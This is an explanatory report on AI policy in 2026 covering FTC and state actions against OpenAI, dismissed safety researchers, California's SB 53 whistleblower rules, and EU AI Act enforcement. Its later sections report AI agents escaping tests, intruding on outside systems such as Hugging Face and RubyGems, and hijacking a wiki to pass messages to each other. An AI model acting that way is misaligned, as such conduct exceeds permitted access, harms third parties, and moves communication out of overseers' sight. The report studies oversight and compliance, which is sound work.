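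The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. It requested the documents it would need to compare the companies' public claims with their internal conduct. However, a subpoena is not an accusation, and the agency often closes investigations without bringing a case. Even without a misleading statement, the FTC could also try to show that a developer's practices were unfair. It would need evidence of substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

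Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models. If the FTC established deception, the first consequence would probably be an order rather than a large fine. Such an order can matter a great deal later, as Google found after Buzz. A developer under an order not to misrepresent its safeguards could owe more than $50,000 for each later violation, so breaking a previously voluntary public safety promise would become expensive.

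### Florida and the nonprofits

Before California sued OpenAI, Florida had sued the company over harm to ChatGPT users. Attorney General James Uthmeier filed the complaint on 1 June 2026 and also named chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant. The suit has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In announcing the suit, Uthmeier alleged that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe while it encouraged self-harm and violence. Florida's deceptive practices law tells courts to give great weight to federal interpretations of section 5 of the FTC Act, so the elements of deception are much the same as under federal law.

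The Florida case involves people who were allegedly injured, among them a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Uthmeier can therefore include claims of negligence and strict product liability, which do not depend on what OpenAI promised. But Florida must also prove that ChatGPT caused the injuries, which may be very difficult. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* also lists a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, against OpenAI but not Altman. Fraud claims like this normally require proof that the defendant knew a statement was false or made it recklessly. Like Bonta, Uthmeier also alleges a public nuisance, which The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls an unusual approach for a chatbot. By November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT,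 the Associated Press reports.

On 12 November, four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits brought a much more ambitious case under the Unfair Competition Law. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, and asked a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They argue that developing such systems is itself unlawful, whether or not a company has broken a promise. The opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' executives on the danger, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

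Such warnings make it harder to claim that the companies hid the danger. Bonta avoids this problem by accusing OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards. He acknowledges that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and uses the warnings as evidence that it knew the risk. Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits are private plaintiffs, so they also have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct.

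## Confidential policies and the people who can see them

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Those procedures are internal, so outsiders cannot check whether the researchers broke them.

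### Two accounts of the dismissals

On 9 October, OpenAI publicly defended its decision to fire three safety researchers, saying that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face intrusion or to METR, which had investigated the intrusion at OpenAI's request.

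The researchers had published their own account the day before, in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation and wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." He says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR.

Wang says OpenAI's reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable to human monitors. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents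 before sharing them.

Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. They presumably mean that they shared nothing beyond what their jobs allowed, since METR could hardly have investigated without seeing unpublished material. If the messages are gone, it will be hard for either side to prove what was in them.

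Both descriptions of the reason could be true if OpenAI regards the way Korbak dealt with METR as mishandling information. The bigger disagreement is about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, but according to the letter, "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the investigation. OpenAI could respond by publishing the rules that applied at the time, without revealing anything about its models.

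### Breaches by employees and breaches by the company

Even if all of OpenAI's allegations are true, they show only that three employees broke rules for employees and have no bearing on whether OpenAI kept its own safety promises.

Sometimes one act breaches both kinds of rule. If an engineer forgets to switch on a monitor that the company's safety framework requires, the company has failed to comply, even though the mistake was the engineer's. If the public learns of this only because a colleague tells a journalist, the colleague has broken a confidentiality rule, but the company's only safety breach is still the failure to switch on the monitor.

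The dismissals could still lead OpenAI to break a voluntary commitment. The letter cites Sam Altman's public commitment on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The researchers fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to justify restricting that access. If it did, it would break the commitment even if it had good reason to dismiss them.

In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) argues that the public currently hears about an AI company's safety incidents only if the company chooses to disclose them. This is a slight exaggeration, because Hugging Face, which was the victim of the July intrusion and had its own evidence, disclosed it before OpenAI did. But when a company breaks an internal rule without affecting outsiders, usually only its employees can know about it.

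### What stays unpublished

Developers can black out parts of a published framework, publish only a summary of a longer document, or mention a document without publishing it. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions a more detailed internal plan for responding to incidents. Anthropic publishes redacted versions of its Risk Reports and shows the full text to a limited number of employees. SB 53 requires only summaries of a large developer's catastrophic risk assessments. Large developers send the summaries on internal use to the state in confidence, and the California Legislature exempted both these summaries and reports by covered employees from public records requests.

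Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing a plan that lists which alerts trigger which response would help an attacker avoid the alerts. But someone who reads only the public description cannot tell whether the company follows the plan.

SB 53 allows a developer to redact the documents it publishes under the law's transparency section only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, according to the text on Public.Law.

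Suppose a developer promises in its framework to investigate certain security alerts within 15 minutes, and blacks out the number so that hackers don't learn how long they have. It must note that it removed a response time for security reasons, and keep the original. If its staff routinely take two hours, it has probably broken the law even though the public can't see the time limit, because SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its framework and redaction affects only what it has to publish. The Attorney General could demand the original, compare it with the company's records and seek a penalty.

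The rule has several gaps. No official has to approve a redaction, and the law does not specify when the five years begin. SB 53's penalty provision sets no fine for destroying the original. The duty to keep originals covers only information removed from a published document. If the 15-minute limit had been in a separate incident plan, the rule would not have required the company to keep old versions of that plan or tell the public it was withholding anything.

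A developer therefore has a reason to leave details out of its framework altogether. Whether a separate plan is binding may then depend on the verb the framework uses to refer to it. A company could breach its framework by ignoring an internal incident plan if it wrote there that it "follows" the plan, but probably not if it wrote only that it "maintains" one.

### Who may report a breach under SB 53

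SB 53 also added whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code. The main ones apply to "covered employees", defined in Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107* as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This clearly includes a researcher who tests models for catastrophic risks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research organisation, argues that it might also include information security staff. The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident covers unauthorized access to model weights that causes a loss of property, whereas the definition in SB 53's reporting rules requires death or injury.

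A covered employee may report information if they have reasonable cause to believe it reveals either a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. According to the statute on FindLaw, the employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not punish the employee for reporting, or enforce any policy or contract that prevents it. An employee could therefore tell the Attorney General about a redacted rule even after signing a confidentiality agreement.

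Other employees have narrower protection under California's older whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected violations of statutes or government regulations, whether made to a government agency or inside the company. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) explains that the law applies even if making such reports is part of the employee's job. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, so the older law now protects any of the developer's employees who report such a breach. Before 2026, such reports would usually have had no protection, because no statute required the company to follow its framework.

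Neither law clearly protects disclosures to journalists, watchdog groups or private evaluators such as METR, so SB 53 probably would not have protected Korbak's messages to METR even if they had described a grave danger. Nothing in the researchers' letter suggests that he was reporting a violation. LawAI also doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

The law applies more clearly to an earlier warning. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October that, months before the July intrusion, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for models to ship on time. Constantin reports that the lawmakers took this from The New York Times. If the two were covered employees and reasonably believed that the poor monitoring posed a catastrophic danger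 or broke OpenAI's framework, the company could not lawfully have punished them for the warning.

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Whoever makes a report gets monthly updates on any investigation, and officers and directors, except any who are accused, see the reports and responses every quarter. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a stricter standard. LawAI points out that the law does not explicitly prohibit companies from trying to identify who made a report.

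### What happens if the company retaliates

The rules on proof favour the employee. Suppose a covered employee reports a skipped safety test to the Attorney General in May, and the developer dismisses her in June for leaving a work laptop on a train. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If two colleagues had lost laptops and kept their jobs, the developer would probably be unable to show this.

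A court can order temporary protection while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other employees from speaking up. It cannot stop a company from disciplining someone for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim, so a company accused of retaliation has an incentive to say it was punishing a breach of its confidentiality rules. The court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

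The consequences for the company may be modest. LawAI puts the government penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, one hundredth of SB 53's maximum for breaking a framework. It expects employee lawsuits to be a stronger deterrent because they can result in damages. But *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that SB 53 provides no compensatory or punitive damages and that its unclear remedies will lead to further litigation. Employees can also use remedies under other California laws, which weakens that objection, but someone deciding whether to risk their job might reasonably want a clearer idea of what they could recover.

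Both publications criticise how few people the law covers. It protects contractors only if a court treats them as employees, although AI companies often hire contractors to attack and evaluate models. Early drafts of the bill also covered contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

California's Attorney General must start publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Until then, the public has little way of knowing whether anyone has used the law's whistleblower protections.

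### A broken policy that breaks no law

In a hypothetical case, a safety engineer works for a large developer whose internal manual requires two people to approve any change to its cyberattack filters. Her manager approves a minor change alone because a colleague is on holiday. The filters still work, and the published framework does not mention the two-person rule. She reports the breach to the manager's boss.

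SB 53 does not protect this report. The engineer is probably a covered employee, but she has no reasonable cause to believe that the company broke SB 53 or created a specific and substantial danger. The older whistleblower law doesn't protect it either, because a company manual is not a statute or a government regulation. California employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, so the company could probably fire her for the report unless it had promised not to.

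Small changes to the facts would give her protection.

| Change to the example | Would the law protect her report? |
|---|---|
| The two-person rule is in the framework, in a passage the company redacted | Yes, because breaking the framework breaks SB 53 |
| The company publicly claimed that two people approved every change to the filters | Probably, if she reasonably believes the claim was materially misleading about catastrophic risk |
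| She reasonably but wrongly believes that the framework contains the rule | Yes, because she needs reasonable cause, not proof |
| The change disabled the filters on a model that could shut down a power grid | Yes, if she reasonably believes this creates a specific and substantial catastrophic danger |
| She gives the original story to a newspaper | No |

An employee may not know which of these situations she is in. If few staff have seen the unredacted framework, she might not be able to check whether it contains the rule. She also has to judge whether a danger reaches the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. LawAI worries that having to make this judgment will discourage reports, because risks from AI are new and hard to quantify.

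Protecting internal reports about safety rules would place little burden on a developer and would help it find problems before they became dangerous. The engineer told only her own company, which had written the rule and presumably wanted staff to follow it. The argument for leaving her original report unprotected is that companies have thousands of internal rules, many of them trivial, and a law that turned each one into a possible lawsuit might persuade them to write fewer.

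### Subpoenas and questions from Congress

A regulator can subpoena an unpublished policy, along with the emails, logs and approvals that show whether staff followed it, without waiting for an employee to come forward. The Federal Trade Commission and California's Attorney General have both subpoenaed OpenAI, and in its lawsuit California accuses the company of failing to comply with its own internal policies.

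Subpoenas are less useful for discovering a breach that nobody suspects, because an investigator has to know roughly what to ask for. The company can also challenge the request in court or withhold confidential legal advice. The material it hands over often stays out of public view unless the case goes to court.

In their letter, the House Democrats asked OpenAI 11 sets of questions, including what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI had no legal duty to reply. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will control the House committees and could issue subpoenas on the same questions.

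### Breaches that companies disclose themselves

Some companies also invite staff to report breaches of voluntary policies. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised a process for staff to report possible non-compliance anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. It also promised to protect staff from retaliation, investigate reports, document corrective action and update the board on substantial cases. Reports about the officer would go to a board member. This gives employees some protection where California law gives none, but it depends on Anthropic keeping its promise.

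When Anthropic published that version, it also disclosed lapses from the policy's first year. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. In some tests it had not used standard techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, so the results might have understated what the model could do. Anthropic concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk.

The late evaluations were a clear but minor breach. The weak tests were potentially more serious, because underestimating a model's abilities could lead a company to apply too few safeguards. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting both, but outsiders cannot tell whether it found others that it did not disclose. They also can't conclude that a company with no disclosed breaches has a better record, since it may not have looked for any.

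### What an outside compliance review would check

In a third-party compliance review, an independent reviewer compares what a company did with what its framework requires. If the framework requires a test before every release, the reviewer would check when the test took place, whether staff ran it on the version they released, and who approved the result. The reviewer would need internal records and staff interviews, because a company can describe a test accurately in a system card without revealing that the test finished after the release.

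*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper by Homewood, Williams and colleagues, sets out the main choices in designing a review, including who conducts it, what evidence they see and how much they publish. It argues that reviews could make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and give outsiders some assurance that they do. Reviews also cost money, could damage a company's reputation and might expose secrets to theft, but the paper suggests that practices from other industries could reduce these problems.

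A compliance review does not judge whether the rules are good. A developer that promised very little could pass easily, while one with demanding rules might fail because it ran a single test late. Reviewers would therefore need to report how serious each breach was, or companies would have another reason to promise less.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, proposes broader audits. Independent experts would use secure access to confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and assess their practices against outside standards. Unlike a pure compliance review, such an audit could criticise a company whose commitments were inadequate, even if the company had kept them.

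AVERI also proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors at the lowest level examine particular systems for a limited time, while those at the highest verify a company's claims continuously, using methods designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. If a company wants to hide a breach of a confidential policy, an auditor who sees only the documents the company selects might miss it.

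### What auditors had done by late 2026

The most extensive outside work so far has assessed risk, not compliance. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied whether AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review unpublished evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but they had no editorial control over that report.

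METR argued in its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that repeating these company-wide assessments looks much more promising for misalignment risks than examining one model at its public release. Such assessments can cover models that a company uses only internally, where a breach is especially hard for outsiders to notice. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own reports on the risk that its models will commit sabotage, in October 2025 and again in March 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6.

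These reviews could uncover a broken promise, but that was not their purpose. A developer might skip a required test of a model that turns out to be harmless, or follow every procedure and still release a dangerous one. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion came closer to examining compliance, but its terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response.

Anthropic has promised a regular outside check of whether it follows its policy's main procedures, and the companies that signed the White House Accord have promised outside auditors for their internal controls. Either kind of auditor could read rules that the public can't, but the auditor and the board could be the only ones who learn of a breach.

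## The European Union's code of practice

Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise to send many of their unpublished rules to the regulator. The Code is voluntary, but the underlying duties come from a statute, the AI Act, and apply whether or not a developer signs. In the United States, outsiders usually need a subpoena, an auditor or a willing employee to find out whether a developer followed its unpublished rules.

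### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53.

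The Act's broad definition of systemic risk, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the Act's definition has no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

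Under Article 55, the developer of such a model has four duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attacks on it by testers, and document those attacks;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, "without undue delay";
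- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The second duty, set out in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, is the biggest difference from SB 53. California requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so a developer that promises less can lawfully do less. In the EU, a developer must mitigate systemic risks whatever its framework says.

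The weakness of Article 55 is that it does not specify which tests are good enough, how much risk may remain, or what a developer must write down about either. The Code fills in those details.

### What signing the Code changes

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for developers of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and a board of national representatives confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that the Code creates no binding obligations and does not extend existing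 ones.

A developer that signs the Code and adheres to it can cite its adherence as evidence that it complies with the Act. The Commission promises these developers less paperwork and more legal certainty, but under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act gives a legal presumption of compliance only to developers that meet an official European technical standard.

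A developer that signs the Code and then departs from it has broken a voluntary commitment, but this is not in itself an infringement of the AI Act. The developer can no longer use the Code as an easy way to show compliance on that point and has to show it in some other way. If it can't, the infringement is its failure to meet the Act's duty.

A developer that never signs the Code has the same legal duties and has to prove from the start that it meets them. Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires companies outside the Code to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Code still has some influence on these companies, because the Commission has suggested that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and has warned that they may receive more requests for information.

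### One missing model report

The Code requires a signatory to give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model. The report describes the model, the company's risk assessment and its safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version immediately and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith.

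Suppose three developers each release a model with systemic risk in the EU on Monday 5 October 2026, and none has a full report ready.

| Developer | Did it break the Code? | Did it break the Act, if it evaluated the model, mitigated the risks and kept records? | Did it break the Act, if it never evaluated the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, sends an interim report that day and the full one by 26 October | No, if the AI Office accepts its good faith | No | Does not arise, because adhering to the Code includes evaluating the model |
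| Signed, sends nothing | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Never signed, sends nothing | No, because the Code does not apply to it | Probably not | Yes |

Article 55 contains no duty to send a report at release, so the missing report is probably not a breach of the Act. The Act does require developers to keep technical documentation, including details of their evaluations, and give it to the AI Office on request. If the second or third developer has no such records, it has infringed the Act even if its tests were excellent.

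Suppose the Commission asks the second and third developers about their models in November. The third has to explain its whole approach. The second can rely on the Code for everything except the missing report, but it also has to explain why it didn't do what it promised. A false answer from either developer would be a separate ground for a fine.

Signing could also affect the size of a fine, because the Act requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code of practice into account when it sets the amount. This presumably helps a company that kept most of its commitments. The Act does not specify whether a broken commitment can increase the fine. If it can, a company that breaks one might end up worse off than if it had never signed.

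The same omission would be easier to judge in California. A large developer that released a model without publishing a transparency report would break SB 53, no matter how well it had managed the risk.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The Commission's current list has 21 full signatories, so several early ones are no longer on it. Among the developers of the most capable models, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral have signed in full. No Chinese developer is on the list.

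xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It objected to the rest as harmful to innovation and called the copyright provisions overreach. It still has to meet the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright, and to show the Commission how it does so.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act. Some measures do go beyond it. For example, signatories must consider "near misses" when they reassess their risks, and Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the Act never mentions near misses. But a company that doesn't sign has no duty to follow such measures, so the real objection is that the Commission may come to treat the Code as the normal standard. That seems likely, since the Commission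 needs something to compare with Meta's alternative way of complying.

### What signatories must do with their own frameworks

A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, put it into practice and keep it up to date. In the framework, the company has to set measurable risk tiers, explain which safeguards apply and how it decides that a risk is acceptable, and state who is responsible. OpenAI's compliance framework uses the same vocabulary, including tiers for each systemic risk.

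The company sends the AI Office the full framework, and each update to it, within five business days of confirming it. It may redact what it sends only if national security law requires it. Each update must list the changes and the reasons for them.

At least once a year, a signatory also commits to assess whether it has followed its framework, record and explain any instances in which it did not, and send the assessment to the AI Office. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement, so Californian regulators generally have to discover breaches themselves.

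The public gets much less. Signatories promise to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, so a company could argue that it did not need to publish anything. They can also remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the material it obtains confidential, so if a company admitted in its yearly assessment that it had skipped a test, the public might never find out. California requires large developers to publish the framework itself, with limited redactions, which gives the public there more information than in Europe, although the European regulator sees more than California's does.

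xAI shows why the difference matters. It removed its numerical limit on dishonesty from its published framework in June 2026, although the Code requires measurable tiers. The full version it owes the AI Office might contain new figures, in which case the company could be adhering to the Code while outsiders have nothing to check.

A signatory that ignores its own framework departs from the Code, but this does not by itself break the law, as it would in California. The Commission would have to prove that the developer failed to evaluate the model, mitigate the risks or meet another duty in the Act. The failure to follow the framework would be useful evidence, particularly if the company had described the missing safeguard as essential.

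### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes, which DLA Piper (2025) sets out:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that exist to protect fundamental rights;
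- serious harm to property or the environment.

The third outcome doesn't require physical harm. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, copies a clinic's patient records and posts them online. The leak injures nobody and damages no equipment. SB 53 would require a report only if the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. In the EU, the leak could be a serious incident if it breached data protection law, because data protection is a fundamental right.

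DLA Piper reports that industry has widely criticised many of the definition's terms as vague or undefined. Another problem is that the definition refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, although the reporting duty in Article 55 falls on the developers of models.

The Code adds deadlines for a signatory's first report, which is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The time runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved. To encourage companies to report doubtful cases, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm network act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

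### Which incidents OpenAI reported

OpenAI told the EU authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion, which California officials had considered too minor for a mandatory report. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July, so if the Code's five-day deadline applied, its first report was due by 25 July. The date of its report is not public.

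A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI did not formally report an incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. Euractiv's headline presents the missing report as a failure to follow EU rules, but the article acknowledges that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. There is no clear breach without evidence of one of the four outcomes.

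News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI filed an EU report on another incident. OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed a report. Euractiv wrote later in September that it had not. One of the outlets may have misunderstood which report the Commission was discussing.

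Hennis assumes that OpenAI filed a report but doubts that it had to, since nobody died, infrastructure kept running and no one has identified a breach of fundamental rights law. That doubt seems justified on the known facts. The wiki and RubyGems incidents could still count as near misses. If they suggested that OpenAI's risks were no longer acceptable, the Code would require the company to reassess its framework, even if it did not have to report them.

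GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* identifies another gap in the EU rules, which do not require an independent investigation after an incident. The AI Office can ask its own questions, but it starts from the company's account.

### Enforcement by December 2026

According to European Commission guidance, developers have had to comply with these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, it treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of these older models.

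The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the law postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which began on 2 August.

*Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model, or ignores an order to correct a problem. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, while SB 53 caps the penalty for each violation at $1 million. A careful company that reasonably misread its duties might avoid a fine, although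 the Commission could still order it to change its conduct. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*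 adds that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to get their "house in order" and said the Commission could, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall their models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents.

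Euronews reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. As of early December, the Commission had not announced preliminary findings, an order to withdraw a model or a fine against any developer of general-purpose models.

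The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). It has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints from companies that build products on other developers' models. These channels could help it find breaches that developers leave out of their reports.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

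The investigation may depend on whether the Act applies to models that escape during tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this puts the companies' tests outside the Commission's authority. The exclusion would help OpenAI a great deal in the case of its unreleased research prototype.

It would help less with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If OpenAI offered that model in the EU, the duties in Article 55 applied to it, and moving a copy into a test environment should not remove them. The Commission can also point out that Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's "development". OpenAI could answer that this means the development of models it later releases.

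The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose. An agent that breaks out of a closed test and attacks another company does not fit that description well.

The Commission therefore seems to have a reasonable case over the released model and a much weaker one over the prototype. OpenAI signed the full Code, which covers more of a model's development than the Act clearly does. But if the Act does not apply to the prototype, any promises OpenAI broke while testing it were voluntary, and the Commission could not fine the company for breaking them.

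## Arguments over whether broken promises should count as non-compliance

In the European Union and California, a developer can break many of its promises without breaking the law. Whether this counts as non-compliance depends on the definition. A narrow definition covers only legal duties, a broader one adds public commitments, and the broadest adds confidential policies.

| Event | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
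|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer skips a test that its SB 53 framework requires | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI releases a coding model in 2025 that exceeds its published limit on dishonesty | No | Yes | Yes |
| A manager alone approves a change for which an unpublished manual requires two people | No | No | Yes |

Counting a broken promise as non-compliance does not determine the penalty. A regulator could record a broken public promise as a breach and demand only an explanation. An argument against fining companies for broken promises is therefore not always an argument against counting those broken promises as breaches.

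### Legal duties only

The best argument for the narrow definition is that companies can know in advance what it covers. A statute sets out what a company must do, who enforces the rule and the possible penalties for a breach. If an authority fined a company today for breaking its 2023 pledge to the White House, the company could fairly object that it had no way to know anyone would enforce the pledge.

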